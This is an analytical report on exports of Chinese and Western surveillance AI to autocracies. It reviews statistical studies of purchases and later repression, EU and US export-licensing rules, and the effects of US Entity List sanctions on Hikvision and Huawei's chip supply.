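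A vendor's headquarters may not know enough to refuse a buyer's request for help with a search. A technician can see that the target is an opposition politician, while a manager in Shenzhen may see only a support contract. The company could more realistically refuse if technicians had to report politically targeted searches and the contract let it suspend one function without abandoning the whole system. Even then, refusal would work only while the buyer couldn't find another supplier or do the work itself.

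## Who buys surveillance AI, and what happens to repression afterwards

A government that loses one vendor will look for another if it wants the system badly enough. Researchers disagree about where this demand comes from. Some think China is exporting its own way of ruling through companies and state banks that sell tools developed to control people in China. Others think foreign governments already want to watch their opponents and buy from whoever makes the best offer.

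Feldstein, who compiled the Carnegie index, stresses local demand. In RealClearWorld's *Digital Authoritarianism* (2020), a reprint of one of his articles, he argues that the governments of Uganda and Serbia had strong reasons of their own to buy surveillance tools, since they wanted to weaken their opponents and stay in power. Jili also starts with the buyer in an account of Kenya, where officials wanted cameras after the Westgate attack. Others see Huawei mainly as a source of affordable telecommunications and economic growth, according to the Stanford CDDRL research brief *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*.

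Restricting Chinese firms should reduce surveillance much more if those firms create the demand for it than if governments already want it. If China is pushing its technology, governments that receive more Chinese money should buy more. If governments are seeking it, purchases should rise when rulers feel threatened, and what happens to repression afterwards should depend on who is in power.

### Counting the deals

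In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested these predictions on 1,636 surveillance AI deals made from 2008 to 2021 between 36 exporting countries and 136 importing ones. China was the exporter in 250 of the deals and the United States in 215.

The four economists began with the 1,300 sources behind the 2019 Carnegie index. Software extracted the seller, buyer and year from each source, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 sources described an actual deal. The economists then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the index, and did the same for 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database.

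Like the Carnegie index, the list compiled by Beraja and colleagues favours companies that advertise their deals. American companies might keep quiet about sales to autocracies, so the researchers repeated the main comparisons without the United States and got similar results. But this check doesn't account for European or Israeli companies, which may be just as discreet.

The deals also cover more than safe city systems. They include sales to private companies, German security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao, and an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. The economists label 158 of China's 250 deals as smart city projects, followed by 124 of Germany's. The economists know the price of only about 5 percent of all deals, so a small contract usually counts the same as a national camera network.

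### Who sells and who buys

To find out whether China is unusually strong in surveillance AI, Beraja and colleagues compared it with 16 categories of customs data that they associate with frontier technologies such as robotics and genomics. For each exporter, importer and technology, they recorded a 1 if there was any trade and a 0 if there was none. They then ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once:

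**trade = β₀ + β₁ × China + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (China × AI) + controls + error**

"China" equals 1 when the exporter is China, and "AI" equals 1 when the product is surveillance AI. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. β₂ measures the gap between surveillance AI and other technologies for exporters other than China, and β₃ measures how much that gap differs for China.

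For other exporters, trade was 35.6 percentage points less likely in surveillance AI than in another frontier technology, largely because few countries export surveillance AI. For China, it was 11.8 points more likely, a difference of 47.4 points (β₃ = 0.474). The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 0.030. Researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, and this one is about 16 times its standard error.

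China's exports of surveillance AI exceed its exports of other frontier technologies by about 12 points (0.474 − 0.356). Beraja and colleagues interpret this gap as 47.4 points, but that figure is β₃, which is the difference between two gaps rather than China's gap alone.

Another regression covers China's exports alone and replaces the China variable with the buyer's political system. Countries that score below 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, count as autocracies or weak democracies. They were 22.2 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, after subtracting the same difference for other technologies. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 2 and 42. The equivalent estimate for American exports was −1.5 points, which is close to zero.

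Autocracies don't buy more surveillance AI than democracies overall. Among the 100 largest economies, autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5 deals per country, while strong democracies averaged 18.2. The less democratic group had slightly more deals with China (2.2 against 1.6) and far fewer with the United States (0.8 against 2.4). In regressions that adjust for economic size and distance, the two groups are about equally likely to import surveillance AI from a given country. This is unusual because autocracies import less of the other frontier technologies than democracies do.

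The comparison with customs data is the weakest part of the study. Customs officers record even unannounced shipments of robots, whereas a surveillance deal without a press release is counted as no trade. The customs categories are also very broad and include steam turbines and radioactive materials.

The two regressions are also hard to reconcile. The 12-point gap implies that China sells surveillance AI to more countries than it sells a typical frontier product. But in the regression on China's exports alone, trade in surveillance AI is less likely than trade in other technologies, by 60 points for mature democracies and 38 points for autocracies. The two regressions presumably treat the customs data differently, and the size of China's advantage depends on which treatment is right. The comparison between autocracies and democracies is more reliable, because missing announcements would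 distort it only if Chinese firms publicised their sales to one group more than to the other.

Part of the 22 points may reflect poor governments choosing cheap equipment rather than autocrats preferring Chinese surveillance. Beraja and colleagues added 167 other characteristics of buyers to the same regression, one at a time. Countries with above-median national income per person were 24 points less likely to buy surveillance AI from China, relative to other technologies. Autocracies tend to be poorer, and the main regressions control for the total size of the economy but not for income per person.

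Chinese aid explains very little of the pattern. Countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy surveillance AI (0.004, standard error 0.049), and adding aid to the regression barely changed the estimate for autocracies. The measure covers aid for every purpose, though, and loans for cameras, like the one the Islamabad deal depended on, are a small part of that. A narrower measure of Chinese financing comes closer to showing a link (0.036, standard error 0.021). Voluntary sales bans by three American companies don't explain the pattern either, because a weaker version of it existed before the first ban in 2018.

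### Purchases in years of unrest

The timing of purchases is more informative about why governments buy. Beraja and colleagues compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself in other years, adjusting for changes that affected all countries at once. This removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, including most of the difference in wealth.

The economists measured unrest with a database of more than 18 million events in news reports. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much a figure varies), a country was 7.3 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China that year. The standard error was 4.1, so the result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they allowed each country its own long-term trend, the estimate rose to between 9.4 and 9.7 points, with a standard error just under 5, and barely met the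 threshold.

Other patterns support the idea that governments were looking for control. Purchases didn't increase in the years before unrest. In years of unrest, mature democracies didn't buy more Chinese surveillance AI, and autocracies didn't buy more of China's other frontier technologies, though they did buy more Chinese weapons. Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction didn't change, though it might have if Beijing were simply paying more attention to a troubled country.

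A government rarely completes a large purchase within a year. Huawei's offer to Mauritius came about two years before the contracts. Many governments that signed in a year of unrest were therefore probably negotiating before the unrest began, and it may have sped up their purchases rather than prompted them. Purchases were slightly lower in the following year, which is consistent with unrest moving some of them forward, but that estimate is too uncertain to confirm it.

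The unrest data also cover much more than protests, including investigations, threats and expressions of disapproval. One sample headline is about police in Laos arresting activists who were planning a protest, so some of the recorded "unrest" is repression. A government that buys cameras in a year with such events may be adding to a crackdown it has already begun.

Beraja and colleagues found no such link for American sales, but their estimates can't rule one out. When they include country trends, the estimate for the year of unrest is 0.236, with a standard error of about 0.14.

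Evidence from inside China is stronger. According to Kao's summary, *AI-tocracy* (2023), an earlier paper by the same four economists, found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial recognition and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also became more likely to export. Xu (2020) compared Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance systems at different times and found that the systems increased security spending and arrests of political activists.

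These studies make it plausible that exported products suit autocrats, since Chinese authorities had already used similar ones against unrest. But foreign buyers may not get the same results. Islamabad's control room has so few screens for its cameras that its operators would struggle to match a Chinese police force.

### Elections after the purchase

Beraja and colleagues also compared elections in the mid-2000s with those around 2020, using an index based on 27 questions, such as whether opposition leaders could run and whether there was violence. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, the index fell further in countries that had bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest. Each standard deviation of extra purchases was associated with a fall of 0.556 (standard error 0.209). Mature democracies showed no consistent decline.

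The economists don't claim that the technology caused the decline. They think both may result from governments tightening control. American sales fit that interpretation, because purchases from the United States were associated with a similar fall of 0.671, though the standard error of 0.360 makes this estimate much less certain. If the result is real, replacing Chinese vendors with American ones wouldn't have protected elections.

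Most of the decline came from election violence and problems with election monitoring. The fairness part of the index, which includes whether the opposition could take part, showed no clear change (0.091, standard error 0.340). Riots after an election lower the index, so unrest could worsen a country's score even if its rules stayed the same. Beraja and colleagues control for total unrest in some regressions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

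The evidence for smart city deals alone is mixed. In the comparison between the mid-2000s and 2020, the fall was 0.206 with a standard error of 0.240, so it could easily be chance. A different regression that followed countries year by year found a clearer decline when smart city purchases coincided with unrest.

Beraja and colleagues found that only one of 21 countries with above-median purchases of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest became a democracy (5 percent), compared with five of 23 countries with below-median purchases (22 percent). Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.19. If purchases made no difference, a result at least this unlikely would still occur about 19 percent of the time. Beraja and colleagues note that the sample is small, and six transitions to democracy are too few to conclude that surveillance AI keeps dictators in power.

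### What followed Huawei's projects in Africa

Democratisation is rare and slow, so it is a poor measure of a new system's effects in its first few years. Carter and Carter (2022), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, looked for faster changes. They used AidData's records for 2000 to 2017, which included 84 Huawei projects worth nearly $400 million in 32 African countries. Autocracies received 81 percent of the money. Cameroon and Chad each received more than all of Africa's democracies combined.

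The two political scientists used an existing classification of autocracies and democracies, and got similar results when they instead set the cutoff at a Polity score of 0. That cutoff counts as democracies many of the countries that Beraja and colleagues call weak democracies, which have scores from 1 to 6.

To measure repression, they used four ratings from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to assess political conditions in each country. The ratings cover how often the government blocks websites, how often it shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors social media, and how likely it is to arrest people for political posts.

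Carter and Carter first tested whether repression rose in the year after Huawei's spending increased. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for factors including protests, coups, elections and internet use. All four kinds of repression rose in autocracies (coefficients of 0.007 to 0.009, standard errors of 0.003), but none clearly rose in democracies.

They say these effects follow "a 10% increase" in Huawei's spending, but their arithmetic doesn't support this. The effect they report for internet filtering is about 0.08, ten times the coefficient of 0.008, so it would take ten more units of the spending variable, not 10 percent more spending. If the unit is a million dollars, the figure describes an extra $10 million. If the variable is a logarithm, a 10 percent increase would raise filtering by less than 0.001. On either reading, 10 percent more spending would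 usually have a far smaller effect than they suggest.

Their other two methods are easier to interpret. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a country after a large Huawei deal with the change over the same years in countries without one. The synthetic control method uses countries without a deal to predict how repressive each buyer would have been without one. The table shows the estimated effects of deals worth at least $10 million, with standard errors in brackets.

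| Type of repression | Autocracies, difference-in-differences | Autocracies, synthetic control | Democracies, difference-in-differences | Democracies, synthetic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking websites | 0.27 (0.05) | 0.57 (0.13) | 0.13 (0.15) | −0.07 (0.64) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.09 (0.04) | 0.39 (0.14) | 0.47 (0.12) | −0.16 (0.44) |
| Monitoring social media | 0.12 (0.05) | 0.38 (0.10) | −0.20 (0.13) | 0.06 (0.75) |
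| Arrests for political posts | 0.10 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.09) | −0.16 (0.10) | 0.00 (0.34) |

On the website-blocking scale, the average African autocracy scores 0.60 and the average democracy −0.87, a gap of 1.47. A large Huawei deal increased blocking in autocracies by an estimated 18 percent of that gap under one method and 39 percent under the other. Both effects are substantial, but the estimates differ so much that the size is quite uncertain.

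Several checks favour a causal interpretation. Larger deals had larger effects. Huawei's spending in one year did not predict repression in autocracies the year before, as it probably would if governments had begun a crackdown before buying the technology. Controlling for Chinese aid, loans and weapons made little difference. Carter and Carter also found no increase in large-scale violence by the state, which makes sense if the technology helps governments pick out individual critics.

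The main problem is the small number of buyers. Only seven autocracies and three democracies had deals of $10 million or more, so one or two unusual countries could change the results considerably. The lowest threshold, $500,000, included 11 autocracies, and the effects were small or unclear. Social media monitoring even fell by 0.10 in the difference-in-differences results.

Expert ratings may also be biased, because an expert who reads that Huawei has arrived in a country may assume that surveillance has increased and rate the country accordingly. Carter and Carter (2024) discuss this problem in *Online Appendix*, a supplement to a later version of the study, and include a check that uses Freedom House's ratings of political freedom.

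The study also covers safe city systems only indirectly. Communications projects made up 60 percent of the spending, followed by energy, and many of the education projects appear to be donations of computers. Carter and Carter say that Huawei's networks generally include equipment that can inspect and block internet traffic. A rise in blocked websites is therefore a plausible result, but that mechanism is much closer to Geedge's work in Myanmar than to the cameras in Kampala. None of the four ratings measures what police do with cameras.

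Many of the largest camera deals are missing as well. The records end before Uganda bought its Huawei system, and they exclude ZTE, whose single contract in Nigeria was worth more than all 84 Huawei projects.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) is a journal version of the study. According to the Stanford brief, it covers Huawei contracts worldwide, so its results should depend less on a few African buyers. The wider sample can't separate the effects of cameras from those of telecommunications unless the contracts are analysed by type.

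*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis that uses protest and trade data, argues that existing research substantially overstates how far China exports digital repression.

### How far democratic institutions protect people

Carter and Carter conclude that the same technology has different effects under different governments. They argue that African autocrats mainly fear popular protests, which gives them good reason to use the technology against organisers. Elected leaders have more to gain from better services and economic growth. They also face journalists, courts and laws on access to information, which make abuse riskier.

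This is a reasonable theory, but the results for democracies support it less than they seem to. Carter and Carter write that they find "none of these effects" in democracies, yet their difference-in-differences estimate for internet shutdowns there is 0.47, about five times the estimate for autocracies. The estimate for democracies is based on only three countries and the synthetic control method doesn't confirm it, so it may well be a fluke.

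Most of the other estimates for democracies are too imprecise to rule out an effect. With synthetic control, the effect on website blocking could plausibly lie between −1.3 and 1.2, a range that includes the 0.57 found in autocracies.

A fairer test is whether the effects in autocracies and democracies differ significantly. The standard errors in the spending regressions are small enough to try this. If the two groups' estimates are independent, the difference is about 2.2 times its standard error for website blocking, 1.7 for shutdowns, 1.5 for monitoring and 1.2 for arrests. Only the difference for website blocking exceeds the usual significance threshold of about 2. Democracies probably misuse the technology less, but these data can't show by how much.

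Elections don't guarantee the oversight that the theory depends on. Mauritius is a democracy, but its national auditors saw only extracts of the safe city contracts. Carter and Carter themselves cite Zambia under Edgar Lungu as a possible case of an elected government using Huawei's technology to erode democracy. A better sign of oversight than elections would be whether auditors can read the contract, courts can see the search logs and journalists can publish what they find.

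## Export licences for surveillance equipment

The exporting country's government may be able to stop the sale of a surveillance system even where nobody in the buying country can check how the police use it. Governments usually do this by refusing an export licence, which is permission to ship a controlled item abroad.

### How a licence works

An exporter first compares its product with a control list, which describes in technical terms the goods, software and technology that need a licence. The EU's list has more than 1,800 items in ten categories, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). If the product matches an entry, the exporter applies for a licence. The application usually includes a statement from the buyer about who will use the product and for what.

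Officials then consider the product, the buyer and the destination before deciding on the licence. EU governments must take into account their common rules on arms exports, under which a "clear risk" of internal repression is a reason to refuse. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) objects that, for dual-use goods, governments only have to consider that risk.

A list can't cover every product, so many governments also have a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item when someone knows or suspects that the buyer will use it to cause harm.

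After shipment, officials can audit the exporter's records and sometimes visit the buyer. In 2024, EU governments carried out 1,353 compliance audits and imposed 144 penalties across all types of dual-use goods. An audit can confirm that cameras went to the police force named on the application, but it won't normally reveal whose faces the officers searched for. The cameras may also pass to a new user, as they did in Naypyidaw when the army seized power.

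### The Wassenaar lists

The EU takes the surveillance entries on its export control list mainly from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 governments agree on lists of military and dual-use goods. The arrangement isn't legally binding, and each government decides how to enforce it. China is not a member.

In 2013 the members added intrusion software, which breaks into phones and computers, and systems that monitor internet traffic. Security forces in North Africa had misused European products of this kind. Other entries cover phone interception equipment and some forensic tools for extracting data from locked devices. These entries describe products fairly similar to Geedge's, but not street cameras or facial recognition.

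SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls the listed products "single-use" because companies design them specifically for police and intelligence agencies. Governments have been unwilling to list products with many ordinary uses, for fear of disrupting the trade in legitimate cybersecurity tools.

### What EU law covers

In 2020 Amnesty International reported that three European companies had sold surveillance technology to China. Morpho, a French company that later became part of IDEMIA, had won a contract to supply facial recognition equipment to Shanghai's police. Axis, from Sweden, had supplied cameras for city surveillance projects, and Noldus, from the Netherlands, had sold software that reads emotions from faces. At the time, EU export rules didn't cover technologies like facial recognition, as Liberal International's *Human rights must be considered in exports of surveillance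 technology* pointed out.

The EU rewrote its export control rules for dual-use items in 2021. Regulation 2021/821, known as the Dual-Use Regulation, defines a cyber-surveillance item as one "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". The item must work by watching, copying, gathering or examining data from telecoms networks or other information systems.

The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain how exporters should apply this definition. A product is "specially designed" if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its design, even if it has other uses. Surveillance is covert when people can't reasonably expect it. Cameras that film people in public spaces fall outside the definition because they don't take data from an information system. According to the guidelines, software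 that analyses faces in stored video could fall within it, as could a complete system that combines cameras with AI. Human Rights Watch lists video surveillance among the products that may need a licence under these guidelines, although the guidelines mention street cameras only to exclude them.

Safe city cameras are usually mounted in full view. SIPRI therefore finds it hard to see how facial recognition that relies on them could count as designed for covert surveillance.

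Under the guidelines, surveillance in a public place can still count as covert if the authorities use the data for purposes that people don't know about. This fits Ecuador, where video from emergency cameras went to an intelligence agency. But an exporter can hardly classify a product by what the buyer will secretly do with it years later.

Wernick (2023) notes in *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents* that the definition emphasises secrecy, although surveillance can have a chilling effect whether or not it is hidden.

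Article 5 of the regulation is a catch-all control for cyber-surveillance items that aren't on the list. A licensing authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence if the buyer may intend to use the item for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the authority hasn't done so, an exporter that is "aware" of such an intended use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

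Being aware means having positive knowledge of the intended misuse, not just knowing that misuse is possible. The Council adds that exporters should actively look for red flags, such as reports that a similar product has been misused. Germany's export authority warns that deliberately ignoring obvious signs may count as awareness. But Human Rights Watch points out that a company has little incentive to report its own customer.

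SIPRI found in October 2024 that the catch-all had been used little, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it. Companies had asked for practical examples, but the final guidelines contain no case studies.

### The American proposal on facial recognition

American officials already consider human rights when they review licence applications. The US crime-control list includes police equipment such as fingerprint analysers, and officials generally look favourably on exporting it unless there is civil disorder in the destination or a risk of human rights abuse. In October 2020 the Commerce Department extended this policy to items controlled for other reasons. However, US controls on cyber-surveillance cover only products that the EU also lists, according to Akin's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, and the US has no equivalent of the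 EU catch-all.

In July 2024 the department used the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, to propose two changes that would have affected safe city systems. The first would have added facial recognition systems and software to the crime-control list. The second would have required a licence for any item on the wider US control list if the exporter knew it was going to police or other security bodies in countries under a US arms embargo or broader US restrictions. These countries included China, Myanmar, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, but not Uganda or Kenya.

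The department said the facial recognition control was limited to systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning". But the draft list entry covered facial recognition systems in general, with exceptions for products that only detect a face or control access to a device or building. The table compares each part of the proposal with EU law.

| Part of the system | EU rules since 2021 | US proposal of 2024 |
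|---|---|---|
| Street cameras | Not covered | Covered only if specially designed for a facial recognition system |
| Live facial recognition | Doubtful when the cameras are visible | Covered |
| Face searches of stored video | Possibly covered | Covered |
| Number plate recognition | Doubtful, since the definition concerns people rather than objects | Not in the new entries |
| Phone interception added to the system | Already on the list | Already on the list |

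When the department first asked for views in 2020, American companies had warned about broad lists, arguing that facial recognition also has harmless uses, such as unlocking cars, and that technical lists quickly become outdated. Of the 22 comments, 11 expressed a preference for controls based on the end use or end user. But the department expected the 2024 proposal to produce fewer than 200 licence applications, so the burden would have been modest.

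The proposal doesn't appear to have become law. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a 2025 Commerce Department agenda listed a proposed rule on crime-control items as withdrawn. This may be the facial recognition proposal, but the firm's summary gives no rule number and describes a rule that would remove items as well as add them, while the 2024 text only added them.

### One sale under European and Chinese law

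China's Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use goods, and other items that affect China's national security and interests or its international obligations. Officials reviewing an application consider these interests and obligations, the sensitivity of the item, the destination, the end user and end use, and the exporter's record. Human rights in the buying country aren't a stated ground for refusal. The law's catch-all provision concerns threats to China's own security and interests, weapons of mass destruction, and terrorism.

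Suppose a police force wants 1,000 street cameras with live facial recognition, searchable recordings and a command centre. The force says the system is for fighting street crime, but two years ago it used another camera network to arrest peaceful protesters.

If an EU company finds that neither the cameras nor the recognition software is on the control list, it then has to decide whether the whole system is a cyber-surveillance item. Its lawyers can argue that the cameras are visible and that the system's main purpose is crime control. If they are right, Article 5 doesn't apply, however bad the buyer's record is.

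If they are wrong, the earlier arrests are a red flag, but the company may still lack positive knowledge that the police plan to repeat them. It could then sell the system without notifying anyone. Officials could block the sale through licensing only if the company notified them anyway, out of caution, or they heard about the deal themselves. They would then have to require a licence and refuse it.

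A Chinese company doesn't have to answer the question about protesters. Beijing could block the sale to protect its own interests, but a Chinese state bank may well be lending the buyer the money. European law at least treats repression as a reason to intervene, though its definition and knowledge test make intervention unlikely here.

### The record of licences and refusals

The European Commission reports that EU governments received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, granted 293 licences and refused 13. They refused about 4 percent of the applications they decided, compared with nearly 6 percent in 2023, when they granted 330 and refused 20. For other dual-use goods, the 2024 refusal rate was roughly 2.6 percent, based on 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences. Officials seem somewhat stricter about surveillance items, but they still approve nearly all the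 applications they decide.

These figures contain very little information about safe city systems. Phone interception equipment, communication monitoring software and intrusion software made up 297 of the 320 applications. If each application covered one type of product, only 23 covered all other listed categories and unlisted items such as facial recognition.

The Commission also publishes product types and destinations separately, so readers usually can't tell what went where. It told Human Rights Watch that few companies export these items and that more detail could reveal their identities. Human Rights Watch replies that figures by product and country would contain no company names. That is true, but if a country has only one such exporter, competitors could probably guess which company it is.

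Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU governments for their data, and seven provided it. Between 2020 and 2023, Bulgaria exported intrusion software, phone interception equipment and other surveillance technology to countries including Azerbaijan, Serbia and Uganda. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) says that Bulgaria had licensed exports to likely abusers since 2018. The Bulgarian ministry said it had "zero tolerance for abuses".

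Poland licensed interception equipment for Rwanda in 2023. Its ministry said a review by several agencies had found no risk of human rights violations. That finding is hard to believe, because Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017.

Meanwhile, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway had launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021. In March 2023 they published a voluntary code of conduct, which about 20 other governments endorsed. Bulgaria endorsed it that year, the last covered by the Human Rights Watch data. Members agreed to consider human rights when reviewing exports of surveillance technology and to share information about risks. They didn't adopt a common list of products, or any penalties for breaking the code. The American facial recognition proposal would have been a more concrete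 result.

### How much licensing can achieve

A low refusal rate doesn't prove that licensing fails, because companies that expect a refusal often don't apply, and sales they abandon after an informal warning don't appear in the statistics. EU governments also share information about their refusals, which makes it harder for a company to get the same sale approved in another member state. But lenient officials would also produce a low refusal rate, and Poland's decision on Rwanda suggests that some are lenient. Figures that matched products with destinations would help outsiders judge how lenient officials are.

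The Commission may have to reconsider what it publishes. It has begun an overall evaluation of the EU Dual-Use Regulation, with public comments due by 15 October 2026, according to the Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*.

Western governments have more leverage over some products than others. China was the exporter in less than a sixth of the deals that Beraja and colleagues counted, so stricter licensing in other countries could affect many sales. It could matter even more for phone interception products, because they are already on the list and European companies such as Utimaco are important suppliers.

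European governments have much less leverage over complete safe city systems in Africa, where Chinese companies supplied every country in the IDS survey. If a European government refused a licence for the 1,000-camera system, the police could probably buy a similar one from Huawei or ZTE, with a loan, and the cameras would probably still go up. Keeping a European company from contributing to abuse is still a good reason to refuse.

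## Sanctions that cut vendors off from parts and customers

The United States can't refuse an export licence for a camera that Hikvision ships from China to Uganda, but it can make it harder for Hikvision to buy American parts and win American customers. It has tried both since 2019. It restricts access to parts through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply with controlled US items without a licence. It limits sales mainly by forbidding government agencies to buy from particular vendors, and several allies have done the same.

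The Entity List limits what other companies may sell to a vendor, but it does not stop the vendor from selling its own products to a police force in a third country. Press reports that call a vendor "blacklisted" can mislead readers about this.

### Where the Entity List applies

Suppose Hikvision buys a hard drive from the American company Seagate, builds it into a video recorder and sells the recorder to an African police force along with 1,000 cameras. Hikvision did use Seagate drives in its recorders, according to IPVM's *US Considers Sanctions Against Hikvision and Dahua*. The table traces the parts and the finished system, assuming that the US government has listed Hikvision but not the police force.

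| Transaction | Does the listing require a US licence? |
|---|---|
| Seagate ships a drive from the US to Hikvision | Yes |
| A distributor in another country resells that drive to Hikvision | Yes |
| A foreign factory sells Hikvision a chip with little US content | Usually not |
| Hikvision sells the finished system to the police | Usually not |
| An American company sells servers directly to the police | No, unless Hikvision is also a buyer or recipient |

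The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which listed Hikvision, requires a licence when a listed company is the purchaser, an intermediate or final recipient, or the end user. The requirement doesn't apply when a listed company is only the seller.

Washington could also list the police force. Its 2019 notice listed 28 organisations, 20 of them police bodies in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. But listing a police force in Africa would only keep US items away from it, and the force could still get Chinese cameras with Chinese chips.

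Financial sanctions can affect a vendor's foreign customers because, unlike the Entity List, they can block payments. US sanctions on CEIEC left Ecuador unable to pay for maintenance of ECU-911.

### How the restrictions grew

| Date | Measure | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | US puts Huawei on the Entity List | Supplies to Huawei |
| August 2019 | US federal purchasing ban takes effect | Government purchases from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua |
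| October 2019 | US lists Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and others | Supplies to those companies |
| May and August 2020 | US extends the foreign direct product rule to Huawei | Supplies to Huawei of foreign-made chips that depend on US technology |
| November 2022 | US communications regulator stops approving new equipment | New Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua models in the US |
| November 2022 | Britain tells ministries to stop installing Chinese-made cameras | New cameras at sensitive government sites |
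| December 2022 | US lists Tiandy, another Chinese camera maker | Supplies to Tiandy |
| February 2023 | Australia starts removing Hikvision and Dahua cameras | Cameras in government buildings |
| June 2025 | Canada orders Hikvision to close its business there | Hikvision's Canadian operations and sales to government |

These measures were imposed for different reasons, but none was a response to how police in Kampala or Quito used their cameras. Huawei's listing followed allegations that it had violated US sanctions on Iran, while the purchasing bans concerned spying and national security. The October 2019 listings were about repression in Xinjiang, and officials said they would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial. Tiandy's listing came closest to the concerns about exported surveillance, because the US accused it both of abuses in Xinjiang and of helping Iran's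 Revolutionary Guards obtain American items.

Huawei's original listing alone didn't cover most of the chips that its subsidiary HiSilicon designed and had made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule treats some foreign-made goods as controlled US items if their makers rely on specified American software, technology or equipment. The US applied a version of the rule to Huawei's own chip designs in May 2020, and that August extended it to other companies' chips when Huawei was a party to the deal. The 2020 rule didn't cover Hikvision or Dahua, but both bought chips from HiSilicon.

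Unlisted subsidiaries were another gap. In September 2025 the US introduced the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, individually or together, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). If one listed company owned 30 percent of a firm and another owned 25 percent, the rule would cover that firm.

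The affiliates rule was in force for only six weeks. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, Washington suspended it worldwide that November, and in exchange China suspended new export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

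Hikvision remains on the Entity List, but in 2025 it set up a subsidiary in Kyrgyzstan to expand its overseas sales. During the suspension, an American exporter can generally supply an unlisted subsidiary like this one without an Entity List licence, as long as the goods aren't destined for Hikvision.

### What happened to the parts

Hikvision had plenty of warning about US sanctions and stockpiled components. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese surveillance giant Hikvision stockpiles crucial parts* reported in mid-2019 that the company's stock of components had grown by more than 90 percent in six months. IPVM's *Hikvision Lobbying Against And Preparing For Potential US Sanctions* reports that Ambarella, an American maker of camera chips, told investors in June 2019 that its two largest Chinese customers were building up their inventory.

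The listing also didn't stop most American suppliers from selling to Hikvision. Hikvision senior vice president Huang Fanghong said in October 2019 that they were still doing so lawfully and without special licences, according to a Bloomberg report in TechCentral. The suppliers could probably do this because they made many of their products outside the United States with little controlled US content.

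Hikvision's chief executive, Hu Yangzhong, said the company's reliance on American chips was "relatively low" because it bought most chips from domestic suppliers such as HiSilicon. He admitted that it still relied heavily on the US for some advanced components, including parts for lenses and light sensing, according to TechNode's *US sanctions to not have long term impact says Hikvision executives* (2019).

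Then HiSilicon lost its own suppliers. Its share of the world market for surveillance camera chips fell from an estimated 60 percent in 2018 to 3.9 percent in 2021, according to Reuters' *Huawei unit ships Chinese-made surveillance chips in fresh comeback sign*. The two estimates come from different firms, but different methods are unlikely to explain such a large fall. The restrictions on Huawei's chips therefore probably disrupted Hikvision and Dahua more than their own listings did.

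The US purchasing ban also contributed to HiSilicon's decline. It covered essential components as well as finished cameras (IPVM, *US Government Ban of Dahua, Hikvision, Huawei Takes Effect Now*, 2019), and camera makers outside China became reluctant to use HiSilicon chips in products for the US market, according to the NZ Herald. In June 2019, almost a year before the foreign direct product rule applied to Huawei, Security Today reported that the South Korean company Hanwha was dropping HiSilicon chips from all its products (*Hanwha is Dropping Huawei Hisilicon from All Their Products*, 2019).

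Replacing HiSilicon was easier for some products than for others. JW Insights, a Chinese technology news service, reports that the Chinese chip companies Fullhan, Ingenic, Goke and Rockchip quickly provided alternatives and solved a shortage of chips for recorders and other back-end equipment. But another JW Insights article says that Chinese suppliers couldn't meet demand in 2021 and that powerful AI chips for cameras were especially scarce. The sanctions weren't the only cause of missing parts, because there was also a global chip shortage at the time. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese surveillance camera maker Hikvision warns of long-term chip shortage* reports that Hu called it Hikvision's major challenge apart from the US listing.

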